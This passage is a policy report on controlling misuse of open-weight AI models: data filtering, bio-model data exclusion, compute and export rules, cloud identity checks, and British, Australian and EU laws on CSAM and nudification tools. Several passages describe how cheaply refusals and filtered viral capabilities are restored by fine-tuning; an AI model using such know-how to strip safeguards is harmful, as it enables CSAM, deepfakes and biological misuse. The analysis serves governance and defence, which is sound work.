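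The experiment's models were also small and fairly weak, since the researchers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard test. Maiwald and colleagues cite two later studies, both from 2026, of language models with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters. Both found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

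Filtering has also failed in some cases. According to Casper and colleagues, one implementation was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and developers publish too little to show why. Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and has sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge.

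If so, filtering is poorly suited to the two kinds of misuse that dominate on model hubs. Making NCII requires only a general ability to draw bodies and faces. Offensive hacking requires specific knowledge, but so does defending software, and a model without that knowledge would be worse at ordinary work. It is an open question whether a filter can separate offensive knowledge from defensive knowledge.

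### Viruses and biological models

Biology is the hard case because the potential harm is greatest and some of the relevant models aren't chatbots. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Training them to refuse requests makes little sense because they can't infer what a user intends, so developers have relied on leaving data out of the training set.

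Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is the best-known example. Its developers trained it on genomes from all forms of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing work by some of the same researchers, that further training on some of the excluded material partly restored the ability. It is unclear how much of the ability returned, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

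Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, made that comparison with a different family. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test asked each model to rank mutations by their effect and compared its ranking with laboratory results, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Between the smallest size and the largest:

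- On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much.
- On other proteins, the scores rose by 0.232 and 0.231.

The filter limited the models' ability with viruses without affecting their other abilities, and it had more effect on larger models. One family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss, while the filter made almost no difference on some others. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured prediction, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

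Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. That is too little to deter most people, but the cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The data was also easy to find, since most of it is in public databases.

When the filter removed only some families of viruses, the model performed worse mainly on those families, and it couldn't make up the gap from what it had learned about others. This result is more encouraging for data controls, because someone who lacks data on a particular family may be unable to substitute data on related families.

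### Tiered access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data itself, so that developers and attackers alike have to ask for it. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels sort information by what a model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed accounts with logs |
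| 2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced pandemic traits | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system. They would send their code to the data, and staff would check the results before anything left the system. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the system.

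The proposal covers only newly created data. Recalling published sequences would achieve little, because researchers and companies around the world already have copies, and anyone refused by one database could use another. In the terms used earlier, d would be close to 1. New laboratory results start in one place, and few institutions have the equipment, expertise and money to produce them, so each can apply the rule before any copy gets out. A limit on new data would also become more useful over time if future models need better measurements than those already public.

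That last condition might not hold. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn what a virus does, and can't work this out from its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences are enough, the most important data is already public, and controls would have to apply at a later stage, for example when someone orders physical DNA.

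Restrictions can also hinder medical research, because vaccine researchers need the same data. Scientists have complained that US committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months and make decisions that look arbitrary. The proposal would lift controls on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, set deadlines for decisions and allow appeals to an independent body. It would also apply to private companies, which many US research rules don't cover. Other countries with major laboratories would need similar rules, or the data would appear elsewhere.

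Two other proposals would combine access tiers with filtering by developers. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends removing the riskiest material from training data and giving verified scientists access to a second category of material. It acknowledges that nobody has systematically set up the identity checks this access would require for AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that developers classify their training data by risk and exclude restricted pathogen sequences.

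Nothing comparable is possible for NCII. The data that an image model needs consists of ordinary photographs and lawful pornography, and both are everywhere.

### What developers say they filter

Casper and colleagues studied ten families of language models and found that the documentation for six mentions safety in choosing training data. Only IBM's Granite has a section on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a paragraph each, and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have one to three sentences. The documentation for the other four, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and Llada, doesn't mention it. The count of six is generous because some of the passages describe safety training at a later stage, which is much easier to undo than data filtering.

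Developers of image and video models report even less. Casper and colleagues list six models that people commonly use for deepfakes, and only the developers of FLUX and Wan mention filtering. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten video models, and only Wan's report mentions filtering. The developers of CogVideoX said by email that they had filtered adult content but didn't say how much.

Few rules give developers a reason to do more. An exception is an Arkansas law of April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against that use. A court would have to decide whether a filter that costs a few dollars to undo is a reasonable safeguard.

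Checking a developer's claim to have filtered its training data is also difficult. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a training run left out certain data, but they need far too much computing power for models with billions of parameters. An outside tester can more easily fine-tune the finished model on the missing subject and see how quickly it learns, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

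## Chips, cloud accounts and export licences

Training a model requires computing power as well as data. Computing power is in some ways easier to regulate, because chips are physical objects that customs officers can seize, and few companies make the best ones. But altering an existing model can take millions of times less computing power than training a new one, so rules written for training rarely apply to people who alter models.

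### What it takes to alter a model

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, made up of one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change.

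Suppose somebody fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 80 novels:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A graphics card that manages 4 × 10¹³ operations a second in practice would finish the training in about 2.9 hours. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, has a theoretical speed about four times that and cost $1,599 at launch. Changing every weight would take more memory than the card has, so a hobbyist would train an adapter instead. This also cuts the time to about two hours, because the computer doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights.

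Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). The fine-tuning job above took about 24 million times fewer operations than that threshold.

Even work on the largest open-weight models falls far short. Anthropic estimated that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200. If all of that went on renting H100s, a common data-centre chip, at $3 an hour, it would buy 400 hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is

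400 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁰

which is still about 17,000 times below the threshold.

Image models can fall below compute thresholds even when a developer trains them from scratch. Stable Diffusion 1.5's published description reports 150,000 hours of training on A100s, an older chip. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of the chip's theoretical speed, this comes to 5.4 × 10²² operations. The European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" only above 10²³ operations. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models people have misused most for sexual images, would therefore probably fall below both this threshold and the higher European one.

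### What it takes to run the largest models

Regulators have a better chance with memory. A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and hobbyists commonly compress them to 4 bits. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the sizes of two of the largest open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

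| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 1,500 GB | about 380 GB |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | over 2 trillion | over 4,000 GB | over 1,000 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory a model also needs. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to keep the rest in memory.

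Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a list price of $1,999. Sixteen of these cards would barely hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. A server with eight H100s costs several hundred thousand dollars and has 640 gigabytes, enough for that model but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Renting is much cheaper. In 2025, smaller cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for each H100, or $16 to $24 an hour for the whole server.

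Cost is not much of an obstacle to renting a server for occasional use, but the renter has to deal with a company. A company that rents out an empty server knows who is paying and for how long, but unlike a host that runs the model itself, it doesn't normally look at what the machine is doing.

This advantage is shrinking. In March 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory available to its graphics processor, for about $9,500. Two of them, linked together, can run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits at home. More severe compression reduces the memory needed. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes, which would be about 2.3 bits per weight if the model is the same size as GLM-5.2. Compression that severe usually makes a model worse.

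Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, gets round the memory limit in a different way. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its large R1 model, to train six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, a single pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter model would take

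6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations

or about seven weeks on the home card described earlier. The small model doesn't learn everything the large one knows, but it can pick up much of its skill at reasoning, and it runs on an ordinary computer.

### Europe's rule for people who modify models

The EU places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model could become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

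The formula multiplies both sides of this comparison by 6 × N, so the number of parameters, N, cancels out. A person who retrains the whole model therefore has to use a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, that is about 670 billion, or about 67,000 times the hobbyist's 10 million.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives the thresholds as fixed amounts, a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A server with eight H100s would have to run for about four months to reach the lower one:

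(3.3 × 10²²) ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10⁷ seconds

The Commission deliberately set a high computing threshold, and its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". That is sensible for a hospital or small company that adapts a model to its own records and could otherwise face paperwork meant for the original developer. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Removing a model's refusals takes little computing, yet it is one of the most consequential changes anyone can make. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the guidelines aren't binding but will guide enforcement, so the Commission could in theory add a test based on what a modification does. It would then have to find the modifiers, many of whom use pseudonyms and live outside Europe.

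### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact and payment details, and the IP addresses they connected from. They would have to ask all customers for enough information to identify the foreign ones, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

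The proposal would also require providers to report to the government when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Comments closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

Identity checks would do more against private misuse than training reports would. The reports cover large training runs, while the 7-billion-parameter job takes an H100 about 18 minutes and costs under a dollar. It would look like the work of a student or a small business. Identity checks apply to jobs of any size, so police would have a name if they later traced an attack to a rented server. The checks would also deter some people who now pay with stolen cards or false details.

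However, the proposal covered only American providers, so a customer who wanted to avoid questions could rent from a company elsewhere. Verification also costs small providers more per customer than large ones, and it exposes journalists and dissidents who have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. The verification rules don't apply to people who run models on their own computers at home.

### The diffusion rule and chip exports

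In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have controlled advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies and partners would have been able to buy them fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, would have stayed largely shut out.

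The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because controlling them would have served little purpose when foreigners could download something better. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule.

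Older controls on selling chips to China, which aim to slow the country's military and AI development, remain in force and cover some home hardware. In 2023 the United States restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers a slightly slower version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States currently allows Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, into China case by case. Congress may soon add to these controls. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills is law yet, but Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense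 Bill* (2026).

Smuggling has weakened the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows, but a small part of it would be enough to matter. If a developer got hold of 1,400 H100s, 1% of the middle estimate, it could reach 10²⁵ operations in about seven months:

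10²⁵ ÷ (1,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷ seconds

Chinese companies can also rent remote access to restricted chips in other countries without moving the chips across a border. The US House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access too.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals find ways round them. This matters for private misuse because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If the controls slow those developers by several months, they also delay the point at which anyone can download a model with a given level of hacking skill. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released models with more than a trillion parameters despite the controls, so the controls will probably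 cause a delay at most.

### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to make chip smuggling harder. It would allow a chip's location to be verified by inspecting the building, accepting a statement from the company, or having the chip answer a signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers were also considering the bill for the defence package in November.

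Answering a signal can work through timing. A computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Someone can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without extracting the secret key.

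The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster has a stake in tracking being feasible, but the timing method relies on known physics, and the doubts mostly concern cost, security and how to handle chips already sold.

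Location checks would help the government enforce the export controls, but not find out what a chip is used for. A chip in a home in Ohio would pass the check even if its owner were using it to misuse an AI model.

### China's draft controls on releasing models

China has proposed export controls at release, the last point at which a developer can withhold a model's weights. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of exports that are banned or require a licence. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final list has appeared yet.

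A large model's core technology would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that separate rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data".

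China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), gave misuse as one reason for the draft export rules, warning that technology for automatically generating and altering malicious code could harm national security if non-state groups obtained it. The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It is unclear how the draft would apply to a general coding model that can do both.

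The draft is lenient on open-weight models. It does not cover technology that is already public, so the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are unaffected. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as reporting and exporting at practically the same time. By contrast, installing a restricted closed model on even one foreign customer's servers could need full approval. Hosted access from abroad would need no licence.

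That makes little sense as a defence against misuse, but China is also trying to stop the sale of valuable technology to foreign owners. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to be taken over by Meta before Chinese authorities blocked the deal. The registration duty, which took effect the day the draft appeared, fits the same purpose. 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, which is simple for a sale but hardly possible for a public download.

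Still, the draft would require the most capable open-weight models to go through a procedure before publication. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained permission for open-source release. The companies did not immediately comment. For now the procedure looks like a formality, but the ministry says it will keep adjusting the list. Reuters also reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

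A stricter version could keep a particular model's weights from ever becoming public, which no American chip rule does. The nearest American precedent is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its hosted models. Those restrictions later ended (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

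China's size condition has little to do with home use. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs at least 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it is among the models least likely to run on a home computer. Many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face have 3 to 8 billion parameters and would fit in 1.5 to 4 gigabytes at the same precision.

### A slow lever on who can build models

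Researchers who favour regulating compute usually start from the supply chain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because only a few companies make them and a government can detect large clusters, deny people access to them and measure how much computing they provide. The first of the five questions for any control is how concentrated the supply is, and the supply of compute is more concentrated than that of anything else in this field.

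Control over chips and cloud computing gives governments influence over future base models. People who run models at home mostly depend on the small number of developers that can afford to train them, so a government would need to deal with dozens of companies instead of millions of users. It could let those developers keep buying or renting large clusters only if they filtered their training data, tested altered versions of their models, or let outsiders examine a model before publishing its weights.

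Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Well-resourced actors have computing power comparable to an AI developer's, and professional teams can retrain a whole model. Skilled developers work with a single machine and publicly available tools. Ordinary users run models that others have published, without changing them. Chip controls and training reports mainly affect the first two groups. The last two are much larger and need little more than hardware already sold in shops. One professional team can publish an altered model for everyone else, so a rule has to stop nearly all such teams to prevent misuse by ordinary users.

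Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. A limit low enough to cover a three-hour fine-tuning job would also cover video games, film effects and university coursework, because they all use the same graphics cards. The government would have to monitor private computers to enforce the limit, and could tell that a card was in use but not what it was being used for.

Fixed computing thresholds also cover fewer capable models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 (2^(36/8)) in three years, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with about 4.4 × 10²³. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more small companies and universities.

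Chips eventually fail, unlike weights, so limiting sales would slowly reduce what people can run. This would take many years, however, and image models from 2022 already run on ordinary gaming cards. Compute rules have therefore mostly come too late to curb NCII. They are more useful against hacking, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws a new model would find.

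## Laws on tools and hosts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Compute rules do little about sexual deepfakes, so lawmakers have turned to other targets, most commonly the finished image. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act bans publishing intimate deepfakes without consent, and also covers real photographs and threats to publish. It requires sites that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also includes a 48-hour removal duty.

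These rules help once a picture is online and the victim knows about it. They don't affect someone who makes pictures at home and doesn't share them, and they don't remove the adapter that produced a picture. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each added a rule that applies before a picture is online. Australia puts duties on model hubs, the United Kingdom makes some tools illegal in themselves, and the European Union bans certain AI systems from its market.

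### Australia's duties on hubs

In June 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, made rules that cover model hubs. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect that December, defines a "model distribution platform" as an online service that offers machine-learning models and lets users upload them. Hugging Face and Civitai both fit this definition. The standard applies to companies based anywhere, to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

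The duties mostly concern child sexual exploitation material, a category slightly wider than CSAM, and material that promotes terrorism. A hub must:

- make uploaders agree that they have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of their models generating such material
- enforce that condition when it learns of a breach
- act when it learns that someone has used a model this way, for example by limiting access to the model
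- close the accounts of repeat offenders and stop them from opening new ones
- run systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for such material
- give Australians an easy way to report problems, and investigate what they report.

Most of these duties begin only when the hub becomes aware of a problem, but the duty to deter and disrupt applies regardless, so a hub can't satisfy the standard just by waiting for complaints. If eSafety takes a hub to court for failing to enforce its terms, the hub has to produce evidence of what it did.

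Under the standard, pictures that someone makes at home with a downloaded model are not part of the hub's service, so the hub generally isn't responsible for them. But Australians can still report such a picture to the hub that supplied the model, and the hub must acknowledge the report and investigate. This could give the hub information about private use that it can't get any other way. The person complaining would need to know which model made the picture, though, and victims rarely do.

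Ordinary sexual images of adults don't trigger these duties, so the standard does little about most NCII. Unlike some other risky services, hubs also don't have to scan for known abuse images, carry out routine risk assessments or employ enough trained staff to supervise safety.

Under the standard, a service that generates sexual or violent material with AI normally has to prevent child abuse images from appearing in its output, test its models regularly and check users' prompts. But a note to the definition exempts a hub that lets visitors run models on its own site, as Hugging Face does with Spaces. This is the oddest gap, because the hub has only lighter duties in the one part of its business where it could filter what people do. A Space's author might count as the provider of a separate service, but many authors are hobbyists in other countries.

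### What changed at Hugging Face

eSafety told Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of abuse survivors. In late 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk of people misusing the models they upload, and Hugging Face must enforce this when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

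Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people, yet the new condition applies to uploaders everywhere. A single set of terms is easier for a company to maintain than a separate version for Australians. The new condition is the best evidence so far that a national regulator can influence a global hub.

The effect on what the site hosts is less clear. Only about 3% of its popular image apps check what they produce, so it seems unlikely that the site effectively disrupts attempts to make child abuse images. The AI Forensics audit of mid-2026 doesn't prove a breach, however, because it tested requests to undress an adult, which the Australian standard doesn't cover.

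eSafety's announcement mentions no fine or formal warning against Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether either followed. The regulator couldn't demand a compliance report from any service until the standard had been in force for a year, which was in December 2025. A hub that receives such a demand has two months to state how many models it found in breach of its terms on this material, how it found them and what it did. Those figures would show much better than the wording of its terms whether Hugging Face had changed its practice.

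eSafety took a firmer line with a British company that ran three popular "nudify" services, which Australians visited about 100,000 times a month. It issued a formal warning in September 2025, and the company withdrew the services from Australia. eSafety expected a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren harmed, but the announcement gives no measurement of where those visitors went next. A hosted service can at least cut off a whole country. A hub that does the same leaves every earlier download in place.

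### Britain's offence for tools that make CSAM

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so an adapter counts as well as a finished app. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

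The ban on possession still applies after a download, unlike most of the other controls described so far. A person could commit the offence by keeping an adapter on a private disk, even if they had never used it to make a picture. The police would still need grounds to search the computer.

The words "made or adapted" come from a government amendment of March 2026. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented it as minor drafting (Hansard, 2026), but the wording matters because it limits the offence to models made or altered to produce CSAM, rather than covering every model that can. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce CSAM, but its developers didn't build it for that. Somebody who fine-tunes a copy on abuse images has clearly adapted it for that purpose. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for offenders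 who optimise models to make this material.

Hugging Face's rule against models "designed" for hacking also depends on purpose, and the site has struggled to apply it. A criminal court is better placed to judge purpose, because investigators who seize a computer may find the training pictures, the owner's messages and whatever the owner made with the adapter, while a moderator has only a file name and perhaps a description.

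People have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A host doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. The section sets no deadline for "promptly".

This protection gives a hub a good reason to act on reports but little reason to search, since a hub has nothing to remove if it finds nothing. A hub that does search for these models and deletes the ones it finds still keeps its protection.

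### The evidence behind the offence

The factsheet relies heavily on the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which found an anonymous web page that linked to optimised models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. British law already banned the images such models produce, but not the models.

This is stronger support for section 72 than the figures on the growth of AI-made CSAM. The 260-fold rise in AI-made abuse videos in 2025 started from a very low base. The factsheet gives the 2025 total as 3,443 and the increase as 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos the year before:

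3,443 ÷ (1 + 263.85) ≈ 13

A percentage calculated from 13 videos mostly reflects how quickly video models became usable. It also depends partly on where analysts looked. The problem is certainly growing, though. IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and urged the EU to act. A rising number of images could justify many different laws, but section 72 specifically prohibits models like those of the 128 victims, each of which harms an identifiable person.

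On 25 August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked sections 72 to 74, which cover the offence, as not in force. Section 255 lets the UK government set the start date for England and Wales, while Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set their own.

Section 77 makes it a related offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It carries a maximum sentence of ten years and was also not yet in force in August. The offence could cover the operator of an archive set up for these models, but not the operator of a general hub who is merely careless.

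### Britain's offence for nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for making fake intimate images of adults. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Hosts have the same protection as under section 72.

Possessing an adapter for undressing people in images is not a crime here. Someone who downloads one breaks the law only by going further, for example by creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, which is a separate offence. The distinction between adults and children is defensible because only adults can consent to sexual images of themselves. It also means that section 99 applies to suppliers, while private users face no liability until there is a victim.

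Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or supplied the thing for creating intimate images. They don't have to prove what the supplier intended. The government's first proposal covered only tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, objected that companies would claim nudification wasn't a primary feature of their product.

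Ministers then changed their position. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the new clause responded to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, another member of the House of Lords. The test they describe isn't limited to tools designed only for the prohibited purpose, so it can cover a photo editor with 20 harmless functions and one for removing clothes.

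A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. This defence is much less useful to suppliers of downloadable tools than to hosted services, because only a hosted service can take such steps while people are using the tool. Developers of general image models will have to rely on the reasonable-person test and argue that a reasonable person would not consider their product a nudification tool.

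The Home Office gave police forces guidance on the offence on 15 October 2026, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). It is too early to judge the law by its convictions.

### The EU's ban on AI systems

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included AI systems that generate CSAM, or realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Broadly, a company may not put a system on the EU market to generate such material, or without reasonable measures to prevent the system from generating it. Professional users may not use a system to generate it either. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

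The second part of the ban goes further than the British offences. An ordinary image editor can fall under it if the developer left out reasonable safeguards, even if nobody would call the editor a nudification tool. The size of the training run doesn't matter, so small image models are not exempt, as they are from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Systems released under an open-source licence are not exempt either, because the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

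The word "system" makes the law hard to apply to open-weight models. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, describe a model as a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A Space is probably a system because it joins a model to a page where people upload photographs and receive results, and a desktop program that comes with its own weights probably is too. A weights file alone probably isn't a system, and an adapter is even less likely to be one, since it can't produce anything without a base model and software to run both.

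A court could take a broader view, especially of a download that includes everything needed to run it. Regulators might also argue that an adapter with only one possible use is an unassembled banned system. These arguments are weaker than they would be in Britain, where Parliament included "information in electronic form" in the definition.

Two other limits protect hobbyists. Putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would meet this test, but a volunteer who uploads one for fun might not. The duties on users also exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so only national criminal law and the rules on images apply to personal use at home.

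The hub is unlikely to count as the party that puts a user's model on the market, and the AI Act keeps the EU's existing protection for hosts.

### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects any company that stores content for users from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. The host loses this protection if it fails to act quickly once it does know. It must also let people report content and tell uploaders why it removed theirs. All but the smallest platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material. In July 2025, Hugging Face left accounts open after deleting some of their adapters, so the duty to suspend users could matter if regulators regard such files as illegal.

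It is uncertain whether they can. The DSA relies on other EU and national laws to determine what content is illegal. If Article 5 doesn't cover a bare adapter, a regulator needs another law that makes the file illegal, such as a British-style offence in an EU country. Without such a law, a hub can reasonably reply that the complainant has identified a harmful use, not an illegal file.

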